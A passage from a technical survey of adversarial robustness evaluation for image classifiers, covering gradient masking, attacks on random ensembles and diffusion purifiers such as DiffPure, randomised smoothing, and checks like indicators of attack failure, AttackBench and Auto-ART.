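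f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin( x / 0.0001 )

The sine term moves x by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level. Its effect on the slope is much larger:

f′(x) = 1 + 10 · cos( x / 0.0001 )

The preprocessing layer's slope varies between −9 and 11, and it is negative wherever the cosine is below −0.1, which is about 47% of the time. At those points the gradient has the wrong sign, so the attack moves the pixel value in the direction that helps the classifier.

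If the classifier behind this layer were linear with weights of equal magnitude, one FGSM step would move about 53% of the values the right way and 47% the wrong way, so it would have roughly 6% of its normal effect. Further steps help only slowly. Each ripple is about 0.0006 long and a PGD step of 2/255 is about 0.008, so every step crosses about a dozen ripples and lands where the gradient's sign is again close to random.

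BPDA defeats this layer by treating its slope as 1. Square Attack also works, because it compares the classifier's outputs, which the ripples barely change. An attack can also succeed by estimating the slope from two points much farther apart than the width of one ripple.

### What the experiment leaves unexplained

Boytsov and colleagues do not establish how their front end interferes with gradient attacks. They traced the gradients during a 50-step PGD attack on a ResNet-152 for each of the three datasets and found no sign of numerical failure. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. The front end did make the gradients more extreme, and the largest and smallest values differed from those of a normal classifier by a factor of 10 to 100. Many distortions of the loss surface, including steep ripples, would have that effect.

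It is also unclear why such brief training is enough, or why adversarial training of the classifier makes the full model harder to break with both gradient attacks and Square Attack. The paper's goal was to document the effect and its consequences for automatic tests, not to find its cause.

One plausible reason is that training uses PGD to estimate the worst-case loss. The preprocessing layer can lower this estimate either by making the full model more robust or by sending PGD in the wrong direction. Misdirecting PGD may be much easier when the learning rate is tiny and the classifier is frozen. Single-step adversarial training collapses for a similar reason, but using PGD with many steps normally prevents that collapse.

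### Masking in random ensembles

Randomness can hide vulnerabilities that a front end alone does not. A random ensemble of three normally trained ResNet-18 networks, with no front ends, kept 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack but only 2% under PGD. When each query goes to a randomly chosen network, the output scores depend on the choice of network as well as on the change to the image, so Square Attack can easily keep useless changes and discard useful ones.

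The front end stops gradient attacks such as PGD, and the random choice weakens Square Attack. With both, the same ensemble kept 89% accuracy under PGD and 70% under a combination of AutoAttack's randomised version and Square Attack, but only 3% under BPDA. Boytsov and colleagues' best ensembles of normally trained classifiers roughly matched the leaderboard records of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but BPDA reduced the accuracy of all of them to 5% or less.

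RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but a developer may still run AutoAttack on one. AutoAttack then prints an easily missed warning to use its version for randomised models. That version averages gradients over several random draws but leaves out Square Attack, so it uses only gradient attacks.

AutoAttack can succeed against some random ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues also tested a random ensemble of three different architectures, adversarially trained at 2/255, without front ends. Standard PGD left the ensemble with 64% accuracy, but the individual networks with only 30% on average. The gradients were informative, so averaging them was enough for AutoAttack to lower the ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

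*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that an attack can miss adversarial examples even when it averages accurately over a defense's random choices. Suppose an ensemble picks with equal probability between two models whose scores are 3x₁ − x₂ and 3x₂ − x₁, where a positive score is correct. Both scores are 0.3 on some example, and the attack can change each input by up to 0.1. An attack on the average loss lowers both inputs by 0.1, which reduces each score to 0.1, so both models are still right. An attack on the first model alone lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which reduces that model's score to −0.1 and makes the ensemble wrong half the time.

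The average loss is highest at the point where neither model fails, so more steps and restarts don't help. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore designed an attack called ARC, which targets the models one at a time. For each, it tries a change that would fool that model and keeps the change if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

ARC was tested on ensembles of two CIFAR-10 networks, one adversarially trained and the other trained on adversarial examples for the first. With 20-layer networks and a budget of 8/255, the ensemble had 61.1% robust accuracy under PGD on the networks' average loss, but 40.7% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone had 45.7% under PGD. Running PGD with ten random restarts gave a slightly higher accuracy for the ensemble, 63.0%. The ensemble was also less robust than the adversarially trained network alone with four other architectures and on three other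 datasets.

Under ARC, choosing among the networks at random, with any probabilities, was never more robust than using the adversarially trained one every time. Boytsov and colleagues end their 2025 revision by asking whether random ensembles could serve as a practical defence. Dbouk and Shanbhag still consider them worth pursuing because each prediction takes no more computation than running a single network, but they call for better training methods and provably robust defences.

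## Do random transformations and diffusion purification add robustness?

A random front end alters the same image differently each time, so an attacker can't know exactly what the classifier will receive. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) describes an early example that randomly resizes and pads the image. Other front ends rotate the image or add noise. BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) has 25 kinds of transformation and also randomises their settings. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and then reconstructs it with a generative model.

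Most simple random transformations provide almost no robustness to white-box attacks. Diffusion purification gives a normally trained classifier some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does. Adding it in front of an adversarially trained classifier has lowered robust accuracy.

### Averaging over random draws

An attack chooses each change for a particular pixel, so if the front end shifts the image by three pixels, the changes reach the classifier in the wrong places and some lose their effect. The gradient also varies with the random numbers, so a PGD step that raises the loss for one set may lower it for the next.

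Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss instead. Write P(x, r) for the front end's output on image x with random numbers r, and T for the classifier. At each step, the attacker draws m sets of random numbers and averages the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ L( T(P(x, r)), y ) ] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L( T(P(x, rⱼ)), y )

If the gradient for one pixel value has a standard deviation of s across draws, the average on the right has a standard error of s/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the error matters most where the true average is close to zero. Suppose s is five times the true average and the gradients follow a normal distribution. The estimated average then has the right sign 58% of the time with one draw, 81% with 20 draws, and 98% with 100 draws.

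No fixed number of draws is therefore enough for every defence. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives the usual number as 10 to 30, while *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) used up to 128 on CIFAR-10. An evaluator can increase the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling.

### Weak randomness and ordinary PGD

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attacks on random defences need EOT. It attacked five defences that other researchers had broken with EOT, but used only one random draw per step.

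| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success | Steps with one draw | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, image transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues, random activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

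Three of the new attacks used smaller steps, and two of those also used more steps. The attacks on resizing and activation pruning kept the old step size and needed no extra steps, so averaging had been unnecessary against those two defenses.

An attack that takes many small steps averages over the random draws even if it uses only one draw per step. If a single draw gives the right gradient sign for a pixel 58% of the time, 500 steps move that pixel the right way about 290 times and the wrong way about 210 times. With steps of 0.1/255, the net movement is about 8/255, which is the entire usual CIFAR-10 budget.

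EOT did help attacks against stronger randomness. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full brightness range, to ImageNet images and ran targeted attacks with 1,000 gradient computations per image. The attack succeeded on 34.8% of images with 1,000 steps and one noise draw per step, and on 40.3% with 100 steps and ten draws per step.

### The invariance trade-off

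Strong randomness lowers clean accuracy when the classifier has never trained on such distorted images. Developers usually respond by training it on transformed images, which teaches it to ignore the transformation. A classifier is fully invariant if

T(P(x, r)) = T(x) for every image x and every r

The front end provides no protection for such a classifier, because an adversarial image that fools the classifier on its own also fools it with the front end added, whatever the random numbers.

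Gao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a problem that has one input. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, and its input is the label plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier predicts the sign of the input. The front end adds a random number with a mean of 1, and the developer can later correct the classifier by subtracting 1. These are the results if the random number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5:

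| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No front end | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Front end, original classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Front end, corrected classifier | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Corrected classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the developer adds the front end, then falls back as the classifier recovers its accuracy. In this example, the front end never improves robust accuracy as it is usually defined. It lowers accuracy under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%, and the last column rises only because clean accuracy falls more steeply.

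They found the same trade-off in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With six of BaRT's transformations, training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. With strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost always failed before such training and succeeded much more often after it.

In a separate summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues say they found no evidence that these defences work against white-box attacks. They make an exception for randomised smoothing, which certifies individual predictions, and accept that randomness can hinder a black-box attacker who has few queries. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had similarly concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for including it.

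### Repeated tries

Suppose an adversarial image fools a randomised defence 5% of the time. A single test will probably count the image as robust. But if an attacker submits it repeatedly, with independent random draws, the chance of at least one success is 40% after 10 tries and 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) after 50.

A defender can reduce this risk by running the model several times and taking a majority vote. With 11 independent runs, the same image would fool the majority only about once in 170,000 votes. The attacker would then need an image that fools the model on more than half of its runs.

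*Stochastic Security* goes further and defines the defence as the average output over all random draws. That average is not random, so an attack succeeds only if the average gives the wrong label. An evaluator needs enough draws to estimate it accurately. This criterion is fair for a system that averages its outputs, but if a system processes each submission once and lets users resubmit the same image, the attacker needs only one wrong label.

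### How diffusion purification works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which places a diffusion model in front of a classifier without retraining either. DiffPure first mixes the input image x with Gaussian noise z:

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

The diffusion time t controls the amount of noise, from none at t = 0, where α is 1, to an image that is almost entirely noise at t = 1. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues stopped at t = 0.1, where α is about 0.90 under the standard noise schedule. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, the noise at that point has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times the attacker's largest change.

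DiffPure then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. DiffPure moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. After the last step, it passes the purified image to the classifier.

Diffusion purification relies on noise drowning out small adversarial changes before it hides the object. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as t grows. But too much noise also erases the object, so t has to be a compromise. The proof covers only the noising stage, so it does not guarantee that the denoising network, which an attacker can target, will restore the right object.

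Purification rarely restores the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect small perturbations.

### Differentiating through the purifier

DiffPure runs its denoising network dozens of times per image. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run, so its memory use grows with the number of runs. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation that traces the denoising process in reverse. This method uses a constant amount of memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

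Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead used a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Its gradients are approximate, but they made the attack much stronger in their tests. Under PGD, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

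Another option is checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else during backpropagation. This gives an exact gradient if the recomputed values match the originals. Kassis and colleagues found errors in earlier implementations, including rounding that changed the time values passed to the denoising network. Their corrected version also processes many random draws in parallel, making it practical to average over more of them.

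BPDA with the identity works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes this to the large changes these purifiers make even to clean images. Simple blurring and JPEG compression stay much closer to the identity. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA, nearly 35 points more than under surrogate gradients.

A weak attack can also hide how much a design choice reduces robustness. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, can guide the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. Lee and Kim found that one form of guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75%. Robust accuracy fell only from 75.23% to 74.02% under BPDA, but from 38.44% to 6.88% under PGD with surrogate gradients.

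MimicDiffusion's robustness was overstated even more. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The original tests left out this step and gave 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73% when a single misclassification counted as a failure.

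### The re-evaluations of DiffPure

These DiffPure results all use CIFAR-10, normally trained classifiers and a budget of 8/255. They include two further evaluations, *DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024).

| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack | What counts as a success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One wrong label in one try | 70.64% |
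| *DiffAttack* | WideResNet-28-10 | Extra losses during denoising | One wrong label in one try | 46.88% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | One wrong label in one try | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | One wrong label in one try | 51.13% |
| *ADBM* | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD with EOT, checkpointing | One wrong label in one try | 45.83% |
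| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | AutoAttack, corrected checkpointing | Majority vote over ten tries | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | AutoAttack, corrected checkpointing | Any wrong label in ten tries | 17.19% |

Better gradients explain only part of the first drop. Even with surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left the smaller classifier with 63.60% accuracy, while PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step left it with 46.84%. *ADBM* reports that more steps and draws did not strengthen its own attack.

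The estimate for a single try has since remained fairly stable. Kassis and colleagues obtained 48.05% with one try, using only ten attack steps. Their 17.19% figure is lower largely because the attacker gets ten tries, so it does not mean that attacks on a single purification became almost three times as effective.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that averaging gradients over all random draws can itself mislead an attack, and introduced one that concentrates on the purifications that look vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reran DiffHammer with their corrected gradients and lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16% over ten tries and 38.28% by majority vote. They dismiss its advantage over AutoAttack as noise. That is reasonable for the majority vote, where the difference is three images out of 256, but less convincing for the ten-try rule, where it is 18. Against GDMP, DiffHammer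 was clearly weaker than AutoAttack by majority vote, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8%.

On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 44.39% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2. Kassis and colleagues attacked the defense and lowered this to 29.69% when the prediction was a majority vote over eight purifications, and to 12.11% when a single misclassification among the eight counted as a failure.

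Much of DiffPure's original robust accuracy came from the difficulty of attacking a random process. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, robust accuracy was 39.86%, about 31 points below the random version. Lee and Kim later compared similar samplers with the same amount of added noise. Under their stronger attack, robust accuracy was 37.15% for the deterministic sampler and 44.77% for the random one, a gap of about eight points.

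*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the role of randomness more directly by giving the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use. It concluded that diffusion purifiers mainly evade the attack and do little to remove the perturbation.

Thorough tests are rare because these attacks take so much compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack started from 64 correctly classified images and took two days on two A100 GPUs.

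Purifiers are even less robust when the attacker is not restricted to small ℓ∞ changes. An attack by Kassis and colleagues makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise does not easily hide. It limits a learned measure of visual difference instead of the change to each pixel value. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. *TARO* (2026) found 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under the same kind of attack and reported that its own purifier was much more robust. That test used only 64 images.

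### Purification with adversarial training

Nie and colleagues reported that placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy. Lee and Kim found that it lowered robust accuracy when they ran PGD through the full model.

| Adversarially trained classifier | No purifier | 100 noise steps | 200 noise steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
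| Gowal and colleagues | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The small drop for TRADES at 100 steps could be chance, but the stronger classifier's 16-point loss is too large to be. With 200 noise steps, a normally trained classifier behind the purifier reached 50.43%, so the purifier nearly erased the advantage of adversarial training. A likely reason is that purified images can differ from the originals by much more than the perturbation budget used in training, as happened with the learned denoisers.

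Researchers have also tried to train the purifier on attacked images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reshapes adversarial perturbations to look more like Gaussian noise, then adds them to the diffusion model's training data. It reports gains with several diffusion methods and datasets. *ADBM* trains its model to turn a noisy attacked image back into the clean one. Both methods appeared before Kassis and colleagues published their corrected gradients, so their gains need retesting.

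Lee and Kim's own remedy was to purify each image eight times, with less noise in the early rounds. On CIFAR-10, this gave a WideResNet-70-16 56.88% robust accuracy, compared with 69.97% for the best adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 in their comparison. On ImageNet, it reached 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the attack had only 20 steps.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, builds the randomness into the classifier. It processes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack rivalled that of leading adversarially trained networks. Later that year, Zhang, Carlini, Croce and others found that the defence masked its gradients, and their adaptive attacks removed nearly all of its robustness.

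The remaining gain is therefore modest. DiffPure with a majority vote over ten purifications raises a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier from almost no robust accuracy to at most about 38%. The leading adversarially trained network reaches 73.71% with only one pass per image. For classifiers that are already adversarially trained, the most promising result is still Stalder and colleagues' four-point gain.

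### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it is a certified method, so its robustness comes with a proof. The developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half under the noise, the majority prediction stays the same for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

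R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. In the worst case, the boundary between labels is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. If noise keeps the image on the correct side with probability p, that surface is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the image, and the attacker must push the image across it to change the majority label.

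The guarantee does not depend on gradients or on how long an attacker searches, but it covers only small distances. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, certifying the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires a p of at least 97.7%. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255, however, can move a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

The developer also has to estimate p from a finite number of draws. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the developer can conclude only that p is above 99.993%, with 99.9% confidence. The resulting radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25, which is too small to cover the ℓ∞ box. Raising σ to 0.5 makes a large enough radius possible, but only for images that the classifier almost always recognises through very heavy noise.

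Kassis and colleagues leave certified versions of diffusion purification out of their tests because the certified radii are small and each image needs thousands of draws. The small radii are a bigger problem on ImageNet, where an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1 for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Certifying that distance with 100,000 draws would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the entire brightness range.

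## What makes a robustness figure credible?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so readers need a way to judge how far below it the true figure might be. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating robustness in 2019. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) report that developers mostly neglected these guidelines because they are hard to apply. They cite 13 defences published after the guidelines whose developers had again overestimated robustness.

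### Checks in order of cost

The table starts with the check that takes the least work. The amounts of computation are for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

| Check | Extra work | A bad result suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack cover the full model? | Reading the code | An oblivious attack | A component with misleading gradients |
| Does accuracy fall to zero as the budget grows? | 100 steps on a few hundred images | Useless gradients | Examples that the attack misses only at small budgets |
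| Does a transfer attack do worse than gradient attacks? | An attack on another network, then one forward pass per image | Gradient masking | Masking, if the other network is too different |
| Do more steps and restarts change nothing? | Up to 50 million forward and backward passes for 1,000 steps and five restarts | An unfinished search | An attack that is stuck |
| Does an output-only attack do worse than gradient attacks? | Up to 50 million forward passes for 5,000 queries per image | Gradient masking | Mild masking, and masking in randomised defences |
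| Has anyone tried an adaptive attack? | Expert time | A weakness specific to the defence | Anything the designer did not think of |

Accuracy above zero at an unlimited perturbation budget proves that the attack is failing, as happened with the ballot classifiers and the front end of Boytsov and colleagues. Accuracy of zero is much weaker evidence that the attack works, because adversarial examples are so common at a huge budget that even a poor search finds one. The same search may miss the few that exist at 8/255.

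Extra steps and restarts also leave accuracy unchanged when the attack is stuck. A targeted attack with a different loss can reveal this, as it did on the network trained with adversarial interpolation.

A good gradient attack should find more adversarial examples than transfer attacks or attacks that use only the model's outputs. If it finds fewer, it has missed some that the other attacks found. The gradients may still be partly misleading even when the attack passes this test.

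Developers have little incentive to break their own defence. A failed adaptive attack is therefore better evidence of robustness when it comes from an independent team than when it comes from the developers.

### Sampling error

A robustness figure also depends on which images the evaluator tested. If a fraction p of n randomly chosen images survives the attack, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

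At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±4.4 points for 500 images and ±1.0 point for 10,000. With 64 images, as in some tests of diffusion purifiers, it is ±12 points.

Comparing two attacks on the same images takes fewer images than measuring either robustness figure to the same precision. Suppose one attack breaks 20 of 500 images that another misses, and the second breaks none that the first misses. The four-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, but the margin on the difference is only about ±1.7 points, because the images on which the attacks agree add no uncertainty.

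Testing on more images does not correct for a weak attack. An attack that overstates robustness by 30 percentage points on 500 images will overstate it by about as much on 10,000, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong figure. That margin also doesn't account for differences between training runs, which a developer can measure only by training the network several times.

### Six indicators of attack failure

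Pintor and colleagues turned several of the usual checks into measurements that a program can make automatically. Each indicator comes with a suggested remedy.

| Indicator | When it is triggered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the image is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Averaging over random draws |
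| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Returning the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | An attack on every component |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

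For example, if an attack raises the best loss from 0.2 to 2.2, the total improvement is 2.0. The search counts as incomplete if at least 0.02 of that improvement came in the last ten steps.

The evaluator first checks the gradients and the stability of predictions on a small sample, since a long attack is pointless if either is bad. After the attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, fix any problem and rerun the attack on the affected images. If no other indicator explains why the attack fails, they try the unconstrained attack.

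Silent success is a programming error in which an attack returns the last image of its run even if only an earlier one fooled the network. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. AutoAttack has a related problem because it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. An evaluator who passes its output to another network therefore tests that network partly on clean images.

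Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to re-evaluate seven defences. They also examined six more image classifiers from a widely used benchmark and concluded that the robustness claims for those six might be unreliable. Their experiments covered more than 15 models, including malware detectors and a speech classifier. They compared the method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

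All six indicators can miss an attack that fails because it is aimed at a wrong label it can't reach within its budget, when it could have reached a different one. Such an attack has converged, its gradients are accurate and it runs on the real model. It would probably succeed with an unlimited budget, so the last indicator wouldn't flag it either.

### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can also try the attack on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test that modifies the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then runs the attack to see whether it finds one.

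For each test image, the evaluator keeps the network's feature layers and replaces the final layer with a new linear layer that has only two labels. The evaluator then draws random points from the inside and the boundary of the ε-ball around the image, and trains the new layer to tell the two groups apart. The clean image belongs with the interior points, so the boundary points are the planted adversarial examples. If the attack can't find any of them, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

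The earlier layer that rounds pixel values to multiples of 17 is a simple example. With a budget of 8, an original value of 100 has a boundary point at 92. The layer rounds 100 to 102 and 92 to 85, so a new final layer with its threshold at 93.5 labels them differently. PGD fails this test because the rounding layer has no gradient for it to follow, while BPDA can pass by lowering the value to 92.

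The test also measures how often random guessing succeeds, because passing would mean little if guessing did almost as well. In this one-pixel case, a random whole number from 92 to 108 gives the planted label 12% of the time, and at least one of ten guesses succeeds 71% of the time. With thousands of pixels, the evaluator can make the planted examples much harder to find by chance.

Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images. For these, the evaluator runs the test again with the detector's decisions reversed. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

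A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The new final layer has only one wrong label, so the test can't expose an attack that picks a poor target from nine wrong labels. Replacing the layer may also remove the very large logits that caused gradients to vanish in the original network.

### AttackBench

Even a well-chosen attack may fail because of its code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the original researchers' code. It tested the implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

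Their measure, optimality, covers a range of budgets instead of a single one. For each image, they record the smallest change with which each attack succeeds, then plot robust accuracy against the budget. The best possible curve is unknown, so they estimate it by taking the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. The optimality of attack i on one network is

ξᵢ = ( ρ·ε₀ − Aᵢ ) / ( ρ·ε₀ − A* )

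Here ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero, Aᵢ is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the combined curve. If ρ is 0.8, ε₀ is 10 levels, Aᵢ is 3 and A* is 2, the attack's optimality is (8 − 3)/(8 − 2), or 83%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. The overall ranking uses the average of this score across networks.

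For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored 97.6% and untargeted APGD scored 97.5%. Foolbox's version of the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD, scored 94.6%. FGSM scored only 62.9%. No attack scored 100%, which supports combining several.

The same attack could score very differently depending on who had programmed it. The table shows the results for APGD.

| Norm and dataset | Higher-scoring code | Lower-scoring code |
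|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | Original, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | Original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original, 39.1% |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original, 36.2% |

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) runs five random restarts by default, while the original code runs one. The restarts use up the allowed passes before ART can try smaller perturbation budgets, so its low score comes partly from the benchmark's limit on passes. With a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255 and unlimited computation, the extra restarts would not weaken the attack.

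Cinà and colleagues link the ImageNet gap to the default loss, which is cross-entropy in the original code and DLR in AdvLib. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the two implementations did about equally well on CIFAR-10, where their default losses differed in the same way.

A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), uses ART's drop from 90.9% to 26% as its main example without mentioning that the drop applies to ℓ1 attacks. For the ℓ∞ attacks that most robustness papers use, the gap was 20 points.

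An attack with a high optimality score may still fail on a new defence. Only one of the nine networks came from a defence known to obscure its gradients, so the ranking mostly reflects performance on networks with useful gradients. An evaluator can use the ranking to choose a reliable attack program, but still needs to check that it works on the model being tested.

### Auto-ART's screening thresholds

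Auto-ART, Talluri's 2026 toolkit (separate from ART), screens a network for gradient masking before running any long attack. It flags the network when at least two of three measurements exceed their thresholds: the average length of the loss gradient (0.1), the gap between white-box and black-box results (15 percentage points), and the gradient's sensitivity to small random noise (0.1).

Talluri's gradient measurement, FOSC, is the average ℓ2 length of the gradient, whereas the earlier quantity of that name measures convergence. Talluri treats a high value as a sign of masking, so a network with a saturated loss would pass this part of the screening because its gradient is near zero.

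The toolkit detected masking in 11 of the 12 set-ups known to have it, or 92%. With so few cases, Talluri's 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. He had also chosen the gradient threshold to reach that detection rate on the same 12 set-ups, so the result doesn't show how well the threshold works on new ones. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and its abstract wrongly describes the 92% as the share of flagged set-ups that really had masking.

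The gradient measurement exceeded 0.1 for two of ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. These were the least robust of the ten, with 60.27% and 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Talluri does not report a stronger attack that would confirm masking in either, so the measurement may only have picked out weaker networks.

Auto-ART also estimates robustness without an attack, using the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI). The program computes the average features of each class, which it treats as the class's centre, and then

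RDI = ( d_between − d_within ) / d_between

The first distance is the average between class centres, and the second is the average from an image to its own class centre. If these are 10 and 3, the RDI is 0.7, and values above 0.7 count as high robustness. Across the ten networks, the RDI and AutoAttack rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.82.

But Talluri set the RDI thresholds using those same ten networks, all of which were defended. A normally trained classifier can separate clean images very well and still have no robustness, so a high RDI might not distinguish it from a robust one. The claim that the screening is 30 times faster than AutoAttack is also doubtful, because Talluri gives AutoAttack's running time as about 360 seconds per model in one place and 5,420 seconds for a 70-layer network in another. The screening may be a useful warning, but a network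 that passes it still needs to be tested with the full set of attacks.

### Verification as ground truth

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If an attack breaks 40 of 100 images and a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, certifies 45 others, true robust accuracy on these images is between 45% and 60%. The 15 undecided images may be safe, or they may have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

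How many images remain undecided depends on the method of proof. Consider a network with one input x, which starts at 0 and may move by 0.1. It has two ReLU units and a score that is correct when positive:

score = 0.15 − max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0)

The best attack moves x to either end and lowers the score to 0.05, which is still positive, so the prediction is safe. A quick proof computes the range of each unit separately. Each can reach 0.1, so this method can guarantee only that the score stays above 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, which is too low to prove the prediction safe. The method ignores that the two units can't both be large at once.

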